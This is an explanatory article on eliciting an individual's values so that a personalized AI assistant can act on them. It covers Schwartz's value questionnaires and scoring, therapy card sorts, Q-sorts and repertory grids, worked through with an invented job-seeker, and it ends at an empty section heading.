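# Eliciting an individual's own values for a personalized AI assistant

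## What it means to elicit one person's values

Value elicitation means finding out what a person cares about, usually by asking. Psychologists have built questionnaires for it since the 1930s, and therapists and market researchers have added interview methods. AI assistants give it a new purpose, because an assistant that books a flight or drafts a reply for someone has to decide many small points that the user never mentioned. It can decide them the user's way only if it has some stored record of what the user values, called a value profile. The person whose values go into the profile is called the respondent, or the user once an assistant acts on it.

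Maya, an invented respondent, illustrates the terms. She is 34, plans bus timetables for a city, and has two job offers. A logistics company would pay her a third more, with calls most evenings. A small cooperative that designs cycle routes would pay about what she earns now and let her set her own hours. She wants an assistant to help her choose, and to help with later decisions, such as whether to buy a flat or how to answer a brother who asks for a loan. She would rather not explain herself from scratch every time.

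### Values, preferences and beliefs

A value is a broad goal, such as independence or loyalty, that a person holds across situations and that guides their choices. Steinert (2023) reports in *Psychology and Value* that most psychologists use the word roughly this way. Unlike an ordinary goal, a value can't be completed. For example, Maya can sign a contract by Friday, but she can't finish being independent. The psychologist Kurt Lewin made the same point in 1951 about fairness, which guides what people do but isn't an end point they reach.

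A preference is narrower than a value. It favours one option over another in a particular choice, such as Maya's preference for working for the cooperative over the logistics company. A belief, in the everyday sense, is a view about what is true, and it can be wrong. Maya believes that the logistics company will phone her in the evenings. Her preference results from this belief and the importance she gives to independence, so it is useful to record all three separately. If the company drops the evening calls, Maya's belief will change and her preference may flip, but independence will matter to her as much as before. If her preference does flip, an assistant that had stored only "prefers the cooperative" would be out of date and unable to work out what she now prefers.

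The psychological literature doesn't clearly separate values from beliefs. Milton Rokeach and Shalom Schwartz, who wrote two of its most influential theories, both define a value as a belief that some way of acting or some state of affairs is desirable. This wording matters little as long as one doesn't confuse beliefs about what is desirable with beliefs about what a job involves. Confusing values with traits probably causes more trouble in practice. A trait is a steady tendency in how someone thinks, feels or acts, and Steinert notes that people may use traits to explain their conduct but use values to justify it. If Maya says "I'm hopeless at mornings", an assistant can work out when to schedule a call, but not what she values.

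Value priority is how important one value is to a person relative to their other values. For example, independence matters more to Maya than wealth. Value structure is a person's values together with the links, conflicts and priorities among them. Maya wants wealth mainly as a means to independence, but the higher-paying job would leave her less independent now.

Researchers disagree about how much of the structure of a person's values an interviewer has to discover. Schwartz's theory holds that the pattern of compatible and conflicting values is the same for everyone, so people differ only in their priorities. Steinert reports support for this from many cross-cultural studies and from studies of change, in which compatible values gain importance together while opposed ones lose it. If the pattern held for every individual, an interviewer would only need to find the person's priorities. But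 these are regularities across groups, and an individual may still connect wealth and independence in her own way. The psychologist Gregory Maio adds that values need concrete interpretation. Two people can both prize loyalty and still differ over what it is and how to act on it. When Maya's brother asks for the loan, the assistant mostly needs to know what loyalty means to Maya and how she thinks she should act on it.

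According to Schwartz, values usually influence people without their awareness, and people become aware of them by reflecting. A respondent who reflects aloud in answer to questions may be putting some things into words for the first time, and the questions can affect which words they choose. The word "elicit" is therefore a little misleading, since it suggests that people already have their values in a form they can report.

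### Describing one person and describing people in general

In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that the study of personality needs two kinds of description, which he named using terms from the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband. Nomothetic description looks for general laws and places a person on dimensions that apply to everybody, as in "Maya rates independence higher than four in five adults do." Idiographic description works out how one person's characteristics fit together. An example, using Maya's own phrase, is that she sorts jobs by whether they "leave my evenings free" or "eat my evenings."

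An idiographic method describes one person in terms drawn from that person. The alternative is a fixed taxonomy, a list of values set in advance, on which everyone gets a score. A fixed taxonomy can still describe an individual. Allport himself, with Philip Vernon, developed an early questionnaire that measures the relative strength of six values in a respondent: theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious. But if Maya cares about something outside those six, her scores won't show it. A shared list does allow comparison between people, which researchers need more than an assistant does, because an assistant has to compare options for one user. Population figures help an assistant mainly as a first guess where the user has given no answer.

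The methods come from two lines of work. The first began with George Kelly, an American clinical psychologist, who published the repertory grid in 1955 as a way to find the distinctions a patient draws. His student Dennis Hinkle added laddering, an interview that asks repeatedly why something matters, and in the early 1980s Jonathan Gutman brought laddering to consumer research to connect a product's features with a buyer's values. The second began with Rokeach, who proposed in 1973 that everyone holds the same 36 values but ranks them differently. Schwartz later developed the theory of basic values that psychologists now use most.

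### What happens when nobody asks

An assistant with no record of its user's values still makes choices that depend on values. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*. They wrote 30 tasks of the kind people give an assistant, from picking a flight to splitting a class into study groups, and matched each with a value it seemed likely to bring out, such as environmentalism, privacy or community. The task descriptions did not specify which value to follow. In August and September 2024, they ran six language models 100 times on every task. They also paid 100 crowdworkers in the United States $10 each to do all 30 tasks, which took about an hour.

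On 21 of the 30 tasks, the answers of all six models differed significantly from the people's. No model came out statistically indistinguishable from the people on more than four tasks. At least some of the models also differed from one another on 27. Four of the tasks give an idea of the size of the gaps:

| Task | People | The six models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a fruit basket at a farmers' market for $50, not at a chain store for $45 | 76% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100%, the other five 5% or less |
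| Buy a battery for $15 from a shop that doesn't sell user data, not for $12.50 from one that does | 70% | 100% for all six |
| Choose the most eco-friendly of four flights, at a higher fare | 28% | from 0% to roughly 50% |
| Add a tip to a restaurant bill (average tip) | 19.1% | from 9.0% to 18.9% |

Newer models have since replaced all six, so the percentages are out of date. The study design also has weaknesses. Running one model a hundred times is closer to asking one person a hundred times than to asking a hundred people once, so a model's answers can be expected to be similar. The crowdworkers were spending imaginary money and, as Arunasalam and colleagues acknowledge, may have noticed the ethical framing and answered accordingly. Changing the order of the options also changed the models' choices substantially, although no order the researchers tried made those choices match the people's.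 Nor can a person's reason be inferred from the choice alone, since someone may pay $5 more at the farmers' market to support local growers or because the peaches are better.

The finding that people disagree with each other is more robust than the finding that models differ from people. Three in ten people took the cheaper battery. A model that always pays for privacy makes the wrong choice for them, and so would a newer model that had learned to copy the majority. Arunasalam and colleagues also object to matching the population's proportions. If 60% of people would pick an eco-friendly product, they argue, an assistant shouldn't therefore pick it with 60% probability. Such an assistant would agree with a randomly chosen user 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), which is worse than the 60% it would get by always picking the eco-friendly product. To do better than 60%, it has to know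 something about the individual user.

Arunasalam and colleagues mainly suggest that assistants should ask users clarifying questions and store the answers so they don't have to ask again. In their study, only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro asked any such questions, and they did so only occasionally, about the size of a tip or an interest in particular stocks. The researchers connect this with the way current products tend to avoid follow-up questions to save users effort.

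### What assistants already store

By late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. Users write some of this information deliberately. ChatGPT has custom instructions, which apply to every chat; OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* lists a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the higher ones. Gemini users can enter what they want it to remember on a settings page or, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, ask it to remember something during a chat.

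The software derives the rest from use. OpenAI started in April 2024 with saved memories, a list of separate items that ChatGPT saved mostly when a user asked it to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a fuller system that began rolling out in June 2026. A background process reviews many past chats and keeps a synthesis up to date, so that a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. Users can read and correct a summary, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that it may omit details that ChatGPT can still use.

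Claude saves notes by topic during the conversation. Each topic is a short file that the user can read, edit or delete, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Gemini can personalize its answers from past chats and, if the user connects them, from other products, which Google says include Gmail, Calendar, Photos, Search and YouTube history. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reported on 10 November that Gemini users were getting a summary of what it remembers, with controls to change or erase entries. Google officially limits the feature to adults in the United States on a paid plan.

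A user could write values into any of these stores, but the companies mostly describe storing facts, projects and preferences. OpenAI names three forms of preference: an instruction about replies ("don't bring up Stan again"), a personal preference or constraint ("I'm vegetarian"), and an implicit preference, such as wanting local suggestions, which follows from living near San Francisco. An assistant that knows only "I'm vegetarian" can choose a recipe but can't tell whether the user would object to leather boots, because the user may avoid meat for the sake of animals, for a religion or on a doctor's advice. If it guesses the reason, it might guess wrong. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* warns users of "over-personalization", in which the model connects unrelated topics.

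Privacy settings limit the record further. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that, by default, Claude does not store religious beliefs, politics, health and similar subjects. Users can switch this on, and then see a notice each time Claude saves such information. The default is reasonable, but it excludes subjects that matter to a value profile. If Maya's loyalty to her neighbourhood comes from her church, Claude would not store that reason until she changed the setting. The record also depends on what comes up in conversation. After a month of helping Maya with timetables, an assistant might have recorded plenty about how she likes her charts and nothing relevant to her brother's loan.

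### Four tests of an elicitation

If Maya answers questions about what matters to her, how far she should trust the resulting profile depends on its reliability and validity, the burden of answering, and the interviewer's influence.

Reliability is how consistently a method gives the same result when it is repeated or when someone else scores it. If Maya ranks independence first on Monday and fifth two weeks later, though nothing in her life has changed, the profile may have recorded little more than a mood. If two analysts read the same transcript and one writes "independence" where the other writes "family", the scoring is at fault.

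Validity is how well a result captures what it is meant to capture. One way to check it is to see whether the profile predicts a choice, such as which job Maya later accepts. A perfectly reliable method can still lack validity. Maya might mark "security" low every time because she takes it to mean burglar alarms, when the questionnaire's writer meant a steady income.

Burden is the time, thought and disclosure that the respondent has to give. The crowdworkers in the study of everyday tasks were paid $10 for an hour. Maya isn't paid. She only gets a more useful assistant some time later, and she may well stop after ten minutes.

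An interviewer effect is a difference in answers that comes from who or what asks the questions. Some are harmless. For example, Maya may admit to software that she cares about money, though she kept quiet about it with a careers adviser. Distortion is an interviewer effect that moves the record away from what the respondent would endorse without that influence. For example, an interviewer might ask Maya why free evenings matter to her and add, meaning to help, "Is it about your freedom?" Maya agrees because that is close enough, and "freedom" goes into her profile. If the interviewer had waited a few seconds, she might have answered that her father rings at seven.

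## Rating and sorting values from a supplied list

A quick way to build Maya's value profile is to give her a list of values and ask how much each one matters to her. One such list comes from Schwartz (2003), who, in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, traces ten values to three things every human society has to deal with: people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with one another, and the survival of the group. Conformity, for example, is on the list because groups last only if their members hold back impulses that would hurt others.

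### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz later split some of the ten values more finely, which gave a list of 19.

| Value | Its goal | In the list of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Unchanged |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Unchanged |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Unchanged |
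| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; tolerance; nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Unchanged |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Personal; societal |

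The list of 19 also adds humility and face, which means keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation.

The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, so security, in the bottom row, is next to power, in the top row. Neighbouring values have similar goals, and one action can often serve both. For example, personal success tends to bring standing over other people, so pursuing achievement can also serve power. Values on opposite sides conflict, as achievement and benevolence do, because effort put into one's own success can't go into helping people who need it.

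Schwartz summarises the conflicts as two oppositions. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) conflicts with conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) conflicts with self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

Most decisions involve several values at once. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Similarly, in Maya's choice of job, the cooperative offers her self-direction and, because it designs cycle routes, also serves universalism, which is next to self-direction on the circle. The logistics company offers money, which Schwartz classes under power, opposite universalism.

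Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, treats values as a circular continuum that researchers can divide into as many or as few pieces as they find useful, much as one can name six colours on a colour wheel or sixty. If an assistant stores "security: high", the label "security" therefore covers a fairly wide region of that continuum.

### The questionnaires and their scoring

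Schwartz's first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 57 values as abstract terms, each with a short explanation, such as "SOCIAL JUSTICE (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". Respondents first pick the value that matters most to them and the one that matters least, then rate the rest against those two. The scale runs from 7, for supreme importance, down to 0, with −1 for a value the respondent opposes. The survey works less well with adolescents and people with little schooling. It also assumes that people hold their values as abstract ideas they can consult and report.

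The Portrait Values Questionnaire avoids that assumption. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as "It is important to her to have a good time", and say how much each person is like them. Even someone who has never put her values into words may recognise them in somebody else. Schwartz has respondents start with the portrait and compare it with themselves, because a person who starts with herself will think of dozens of traits that the portrait doesn't mention, and may overlook the one value it does.

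Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, describe the current version, the PVQ-RR. It has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of the 19 values. The six answers run from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and four of them express some degree of likeness because people tend to find most values at least somewhat appealing. Nine in ten respondents finish in four to eight minutes. Schwartz reports that the answers separated all 19 values in 65% of 90 samples, while in the rest some neighbouring values were not clearly separated. Consistency also varies between values, which matters when relying on a single score.

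Scoring takes two steps. The first is to average the three ratings for each value. Maya gives the three portraits for self-direction in action 5, 6 and 5, so her mean is 5.33. The second is to subtract her average over all 57 portraits, which is 4.20. The result is her centred score, here +1.13. Five of her 19 scores look like this:

| Value | Maya's ratings | Mean | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
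| Self-direction: action | 5, 6, 5 | 5.33 | +1.13 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | +0.80 |
| Security: personal | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | +0.13 |
| Tradition | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 | −0.87 |
| Power: resources | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 | −1.87 |

Her friend Owen, also invented, gives the same three portraits 5, 6 and 5, but his average over all 57 is 5.20. His centred score for self-direction in action is therefore only +0.13. He rates nearly everyone in the questionnaire as a lot like himself, and the independent people only slightly higher than his average.

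Schwartz gives two reasons for centring scores. First, people use rating scales differently, and some mark nearly everything as important while others stay near the middle. Second, behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so a value's importance has to be judged against the others that a decision involves. Schwartz's scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), sets out which analyses need centred scores and which need the original ones.

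Centring also removes a person's average rating, which Borg and Bardi (2016) argue in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* may reflect more than a habit of ticking high boxes. People with a higher average may be more "value-guided", meaning that they care more about guiding principles. Among 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, the average rating predicted well-being, including optimism and a sense of direction in life. After centring, the values' correlations with a sense of direction became too small to matter in practice.

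A habit of choosing the high end of every scale could explain some of the link between people's average value rating and their well-being, since the same people rated both. But the average rating poorly predicted how religious people were or how often they met friends, which is some evidence that habit isn't the whole explanation. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre the ratings by subtracting each person's average from their scores.

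An assistant with one user mostly doesn't need to decide whether to centre the scores. Subtracting Maya's average of 4.20 from all her scores changes neither their order nor the gaps between them. Centring makes a difference only when somebody compares her scores with Owen's or with a population average. The simplest solution is to store her average with the centred scores, so that the original ratings can be recovered. The average may also be useful in itself. If Borg and Bardi are right, Owen would mind a dull but well-paid job more than his centred scores suggest.

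### Whether the circle describes each person

Most of the evidence for Schwartz's circle comes from comparing people with one another. Researchers correlate the ratings across a sample and use multidimensional scaling to draw a map on which highly correlated values lie close together. The map usually looks like the circle. But it shows only that people who rate stimulation highly tend to rate security lower than other people do. Maya might still care a great deal about both and feel no conflict between them.

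The group pattern allows for many such people. In *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) estimated that the most opposed values correlate at between −0.20 and +0.04 in the groups of studies that best matched the theory. If two values correlate at −0.20 and ratings follow a bell curve, about 22% of people are above average on both, compared with 25% if the values were unrelated. The real opposition may be stronger, because a habit of rating everything high pushes all the correlations upwards. Still, an assistant that inferred Maya's view of security from her view of stimulation would often be wrong.

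Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017), in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, tested the structure with unfolding, which puts people and values on the same map. The more highly a person rates a value, the closer their point should be to it. In the simplest version, researchers subtract each rating on a six-point scale from 6 to get a distance, so a rating of 6 becomes 0 and a rating of 1 becomes 5. A computer program then moves the points to minimise stress, the sum of the squared differences between these distances and the distances on the map.

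This is a test because each person gets only one point. If self-direction and security lie on opposite sides of the map, Maya's point can't be close to both. If she rates both far above her other values, no position will fit her ratings well, and her share of the stress will be large. Someone who rates all the values about the same can be placed near the centre.

The five samples were 2,261 people representative of Britain, 327 British psychology students, 69 other British students, 151 American adults and 75 students in Iran, and they answered different versions of Schwartz's questionnaires. Although the program did not assume a circle, the values formed a clear one in every sample, largely in the order the theory predicts, and the map represented most individuals well. The psychologists Timo Gollan and Erich Witte had also concluded in 2014 that the structure exists within individual adults.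 They tested whether each person's profile fit a given circle, whereas unfolding can also show that there is no circle.

These results are better evidence about individuals than correlations are, but "within persons" overstates what they show. The program uses everyone's answers together to place the values on one shared map, and gives each person only a location on it. It doesn't draw a separate map for Maya, and it couldn't do so reliably from one rating of each value. The analysis supports the claim that a common circle reproduces most people's profiles fairly well, but it doesn't show whether Maya experiences independence and security as conflicting when she makes a decision.

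Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, argue that researchers have treated such questions as one. They separate a person's general values from the values active at a particular moment, and for each they distinguish differences between people from patterns within one person. A questionnaire that Maya fills in once can't show which of her values rise and fall together from one day to the next.

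The circle also fits some samples better than others. Steinmetz and colleagues collected 318 correlation tables, covering 251,239 people, and grouped them by similarity into eight clusters. Three clusters matched the circle well, but two clearly didn't. In those two, openness and self-enhancement values formed one group, and conservation and self-transcendence values formed another. One of the two clusters consisted almost entirely of European Social Survey samples, mostly from Eastern Europe. Other Eastern European samples fitted better, so region alone doesn't explain the poor fit.

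Steinmetz and colleagues also point to earlier work showing that multidimensional scaling is biased towards producing circles, which weakens some of the older evidence that values form a circle. In *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries Still Remains an Ellipse*, Strack and Dobewall found that the circle is flattened in Europe's poorer countries, so one of the two oppositions separates people less than the other. These findings don't show that any particular person departs from the circle, but they make it risky to assume that a new respondent fits it.

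The most sensible use of the circle is probably to decide what to ask next. Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch, in *Development of intraindividual value structures in middle childhood*, used unfolding to score how closely each child's values follow the usual pattern. An interviewer can judge the fit informally. If Maya rates both stimulation and personal security at 6, she may want adventurous holidays and a steady salary. The interviewer can ask her about this and shouldn't assume that one of the ratings is careless.

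### Values that the list misses

Schwartz has some evidence that his list is close to complete. Researchers in 18 countries added values they thought might be missing, and the additions correlated as expected with values already on the list. But a value can fit into Schwartz's circle of values without having an item in the questionnaire.

Peace of mind, for example, fits Schwartz's circle of values but is not among his ten values or his 19, so a respondent who would turn down a promotion for it has to express that through portraits about something else. Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019), in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz's...*, used answers from 3,272 residents of Mannheim, Germany, who had completed a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and a German questionnaire of different origin. The researchers grouped German items such as inner peace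 and a clear conscience as "peace of mind", which fitted the circle well, close to security.

Religion, by contrast, fell in a plausible place, near tradition, conformity and security, but fitted worse than any other value. Borg and colleagues suggest that for most people religion is partly separate from the other values, with no systematic connection to them. An assistant could therefore misjudge a convert who broke with her family's customs if her profile records her faith as a high score for tradition.

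The same study compared the two questionnaires' versions of security. The German items mention health and security in general, while Schwartz's mention safe surroundings and threats to the country. The two versions lay some way apart on the combined map, so two lists can use the same word for a value and still measure rather different things.

Borg and colleagues also report that 97% of respondents were within two standard deviations of the average misfit. This shows that few people fitted much worse than average, but it is not strong support for the circle within individuals, because about 95% of cases lie that close to the average in any bell-shaped distribution. For the claim that the average fit is good, the researchers rely on the low stress of the whole map.

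### Lists that leave room for conversation

Therapists also use lists of values, but mostly to start a conversation. The best-known card sort comes from motivational interviewing, a counselling style that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed to help people, at first problem drinkers, find their own reasons for change. Miller and his colleagues at the University of New Mexico published a deck of 83 cards in 2001. Each card has a value and a short explanation. The client sorts the cards into "very important", "important" and "not important" piles, then picks a handful from the top pile, ranks them and talks about them with the counsellor. The counsellor typically asks what a value means to the client, how it shows in their life, and how drinking fits with it.

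The deck includes some values that Schwartz's list misses, such as inner peace and God's will. It also has separate cards for autonomy (being self-determined) and independence (not having to depend on others). Maya might put autonomy in the top pile because she wants to set her own hours, and independence in the middle one because she is happy to lean on her friends. The designers still wrote every printed card, but the client explains the choices. Whoever builds the value profile has to write those explanations down, because a record of the top five cards alone gives only scores on a supplied list.

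Acceptance and commitment therapy, which Steven Hayes and his colleagues developed, also uses card sorts. Its therapists try to help people act on what matters to them even when painful thoughts and feelings get in the way. Their decks often include blank cards on which clients can write missing values. Maya could write "being home when my father rings". Blank cards reduce the designer's influence on the content, though probably less than it seems. Maya reaches them after reading dozens of professionally worded values, so she may well leave them blank or write something in the same style. An interviewer who wants her own words could give her the blank cards first.

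Therapists in this tradition also check whether a value is really the client's, often by asking whether the client would still choose it if nobody else could ever know. It would be useful to ask Maya this about lending money to her brother. If she would do it only so that the family heard about it, "generosity" is the wrong entry in her profile.

The Valued Living Questionnaire comes from the same therapy. Kelly Wilson and colleagues, who published a study of it in 2010, built it around ten areas of life: family, intimate relationships, parenting, friends, work, education, recreation, spirituality, community life and looking after one's body. Respondents rate each area from 1 to 10 for its importance to them, and again for how consistently they acted on their values there during the past week. The therapist multiplies the two ratings for each area and averages the ten products to get an overall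 score.

Multiplying importance by consistency hides the gap between them. Suppose Maya rates friends 9 for importance and 4 for consistency, and community life 6 for both. Both products are 36, but only her friendships show a large gap between what she cares about and how she lives. The separate ratings are therefore more useful to an assistant than the overall score. The consistency rating, which Schwartz's questionnaires lack, can also keep an assistant from inferring values from behaviour alone. Maya rated friends 9 for importance, but her calendar from the past week would suggest that she doesn't care much about them.

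This questionnaire lists areas of life but not the values in them. Maya and Owen can both rate work as a 9, with Maya thinking of craftsmanship and Owen of a pension. Each is free to decide what "my values" at work are, but unless somebody asks what they decided, the profile contains only the name of the area and two numbers.

A Q-sort, which the British psychologist William Stephenson introduced in 1935, makes respondents weigh statements against one another. They place cards, each with one statement on it, on a grid with a fixed number of spaces per column. With 25 statements, the nine columns might hold 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 cards, from "least like me" to "most like me". The "most like me" column has only one space, so if Maya wants to put both "I decide how I spend my evenings" and "I turn up when my family needs me" there, she has to place at least one of them lower.

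The grid has much the same effect as centring. If the columns run from −4 to +4, everyone's average is zero, so nobody can rate everything high. Like centring, the grid loses the fact that Owen is enthusiastic about almost everything. It may also force a distinction that isn't there, for example when a respondent cares equally about three things but has only one top space.

The statements in a Q-sort come from more varied sources than in the other methods. Some researchers write them from a theory, while others take them from interviews, sometimes with the people who will sort them. An interviewer could write Maya's 25 cards entirely from things she has said. The content would then be nearly all hers, apart from the selection and the shape of the grid. But this kind of Q-sort requires an interview first, so it is no longer a quick alternative to one. Maya can also sort the same cards twice,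 once for how she lives now and once for how she would like to live. The cards that move furthest show where she is dissatisfied.

### What an assistant can't learn from Maya's scores

Maya's centred scores favour the cooperative. She scores +1.13 on self-direction in action and −1.87 on power over resources, so an assistant that compared the two jobs by these scores would tell her to turn down the higher salary. That might be bad advice. Maya sees little of herself in Schwartz's portraits for wealth, which describe people who want to be rich and own expensive things, but she wants money so that she can buy a flat and stop worrying about her landlord. The questionnaire has no place to record this link from money to independence, which is part of her value structure.

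The scores also don't show how much salary she would give up for a free evening. The gap of 3.00 points between self-direction and power is measured on a scale of how much she resembles imaginary people. She might not mind one evening call a week but refuse four at any salary. Working out how she would trade salary against free evenings would take further questions about actual jobs.

The scores also describe general priorities, which Schwartz notes may differ from a person's priorities in a given situation. He deliberately leaves context out of the portraits, but researchers can change the instructions to ask about work or family, which would help if Maya is bold about her career and cautious with her relatives. Even then, an assistant can't tell from a high score for dependability whether she should lend her brother the money, because the score doesn't show what she thinks a dependable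 sister does.

A person can also score high on one value because of another. If Maya keeps her evenings free because her father calls at seven, she may well rate a description of a woman who likes to plan her own time as "very much like me". That raises her score for self-direction, although her reason is closer to benevolence. An assistant that relied on that score might recommend a job abroad that leaves her evenings free but puts her nine time zones away from her father.

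## Finding a person's own distinctions with a repertory grid

A repertory grid is a table that records how one person tells a set of things apart. The things are called elements, and in Maya's case they are jobs. Each distinction she draws between them is called a construct, and she names its two ends, or poles, in her own words, such as "leaves my evenings free / eats my evenings". She rates every element on every construct, and the ratings fill the table. Kelly's patients compared people from their own lives, but the elements can be almost anything. Unlike Schwartz's questionnaires, a grid doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what Maya might care about.

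### Choosing the elements

Shaw and McKnight (1981), in *Personal Decision-Making and Problem-Solving*, advise people to state what they want to find out before they start. Maya wants to choose between two job offers, so her elements are offer A from the logistics company, offer B from the cooperative, her present job, and an old job at a railway company. The elements should all be of one type. Shaw and McKnight warn against adding "books" to a list of newspapers, because such a general entry is hard to compare with individual newspapers.

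An interviewer can supply the elements or let the respondent name them. In *Change in self-construal*, Wozniak, Hare and colleagues (2024) gave 12 women in psychiatric units for mothers and babies the same ten elements, such as "ideal self as mother", to make their grids easier to compare. An assistant with one user doesn't need that comparison. Shaw and McKnight prefer elements that come from the respondent, because people act on their own view of the world.

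The choice of elements also limits which constructs can come up. In *Exploring the Design Space of Aesthetics with the Repertory Grid Technique*, Baum (2020) used grid interviews to find out which visual features people notice in network diagrams. Baum points out that respondents will probably overlook anything all the elements share. Maya's four jobs are all in transport, so comparing them is unlikely to reveal whether she loves transport or is sick of it. Baum suggests asking for more elements that differ from the first ones, or adding imaginary best and worst cases. Maya adds an ideal job and a dreaded job, which makes six elements.

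Six elements keep the arithmetic easy to follow, but they are too few for a real elicitation. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* recommends at least ten elements and ten constructs, and cites a review that found published grids averaged ten to fifteen elements. Maya could reach ten by adding voluntary work and the jobs of friends she envies or pities.

### Eliciting the constructs

Kelly's original method uses triads, or sets of three elements. The interviewer shows Maya three cards, one each for her present job and the two offers, and asks how two of them are alike but different from the third. She says her present job and the cooperative leave her evenings free, while the logistics company "eats my evenings". The interviewer writes down her exact words.

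The next triad is the two offers and the railway job. Maya says she was proud of her railway work and would be proud of the logistics work too, because she would be planning the routes that take medicines to village pharmacies. She says the cooperative's job would be "work I just get through", since most of its cycle routes never get built. An assistant that had only her scores on a list of values might well have guessed the opposite about the two offers.

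Six elements make 20 possible triads and ten make 120, so the interviewer uses only some of them. Shaw and McKnight choose triads so that every element appears equally often.

Comparing two elements at a time is simpler than comparing three. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* describes Daniel, a 27-year-old teacher with panic attacks, whose interviewer asked whether he and his mother were more similar or more different. He said they were similar because both were anxious, and gave "relaxed" as the opposite. García-Mieres, Usall and colleagues (2020) also used pairs with 85 outpatients in *Placing Cognitive Rigidity in Interpersonal Context in Psychosis*. Triads may produce more varied kinds of constructs, as they did when 24 people completed grids by both methods. Shaw and McKnight find that a mixture of methods suits most people, so an interviewer could start Maya on triads and switch to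 pairs if she gets stuck.

The second pole matters because it determines what the first one means. Bourne and Jankowicz (2024), in *George Kelly's Legacy*, give the example of "good", which means one thing as opposed to "inadequate" and another as opposed to "evil". To get the second pole, the interviewer can ask how the third element differs from the first two or ask for the opposite of what those two share. Experiments comparing these questions found that asking for an opposite produces more socially undesirable second poles. Maya actually contrasts "work I am proud of" with "work I just get through", but if asked for an opposite, she might say "work I am ashamed of", which describes none of her jobs.

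An interviewer can also supply the constructs. ACAT's *The Use of the Dyad Grid in CAT* describes a grid with ten prewritten constructs, used in cognitive analytic therapy, a short form of psychotherapy. Supplying the constructs saves time and makes grids comparable, but like any fixed list, it can miss the distinctions a person would draw themselves.

Some evidence suggests that a person's own constructs are more informative than supplied ones. Adams-Webber (1998), in *Differentiation and Sociality in Terms of Elicited and Provided Constructs*, had 30 undergraduates each talk briefly with a partner they hadn't met. Each then guessed the partner's self-ratings, both on the partner's own constructs and on supplied ones. The guesses were significantly more accurate on the partner's own constructs. An assistant has a similar task, but it has to predict choices rather than self-ratings.

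Baum stops when three comparisons in a row produce no new construct. His respondents can't see their earlier answers, because they might otherwise hunt for synonyms to avoid repeating themselves. Some constructs aren't worth keeping. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* gives the example of hair colour in therapy, and "has a car park" might be one for Maya. If a construct is vague, such as "better / worse", Bourne and Jankowicz ask "in what way, specifically?" and replace it with the answer.

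### Marking the preferred pole and rating

Maya next marks which pole of each construct she prefers. The analyst then arranges every scale so that 7 stands for the preferred pole and 1 for the other. If one scale is reversed, its correlations with the other constructs change sign, and a conflict between two constructs can look like agreement. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* warns that researchers have underestimated how far carelessly arranged poles distort an analysis. OpenRepGrid, a free software package for analysing grids, can work out the preferred pole from the rating of the ideal element.

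Sometimes a person prefers neither pole. If Maya rates her ideal job 4 on "talkative office / silent office", she may want something in between, or she may see drawbacks at both ends. An assistant shouldn't assume that more of either is better.

There are three common ways to place the elements on a construct. Sorting them under one pole or the other is easiest, but it treats a job with one late call a month like a job with four a week. Ranking shows finer differences, but Maya has to separate jobs that seem equal to her. Wozniak and colleagues chose ranking to make the task lighter for women who were seriously unwell. A rating scale allows ties, and seven points are usually enough. If a construct doesn't apply to a job, the cell should stay blank, because a 4 would mean the job lies halfway between the poles.

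These are Maya's ratings:

| Construct (7 = first pole) | Present job | Offer A: logistics | Offer B: cooperative | Past job: railway | Ideal job | Dreaded job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves my evenings free / eats my evenings | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Work I am proud of / work I just get through | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

The first step in the analysis is to read the table with her. Each column describes a job in her terms, and each row shows how she uses a construct. For larger grids, software groups similar rows and columns. Bourne and Jankowicz use the results to decide what to ask next. In their example, a man's ratings of five managers suggest that he cares most for the ones who are good with figures, so the interviewer asks him to say more about the others.

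### How the choice of elements changes the finding

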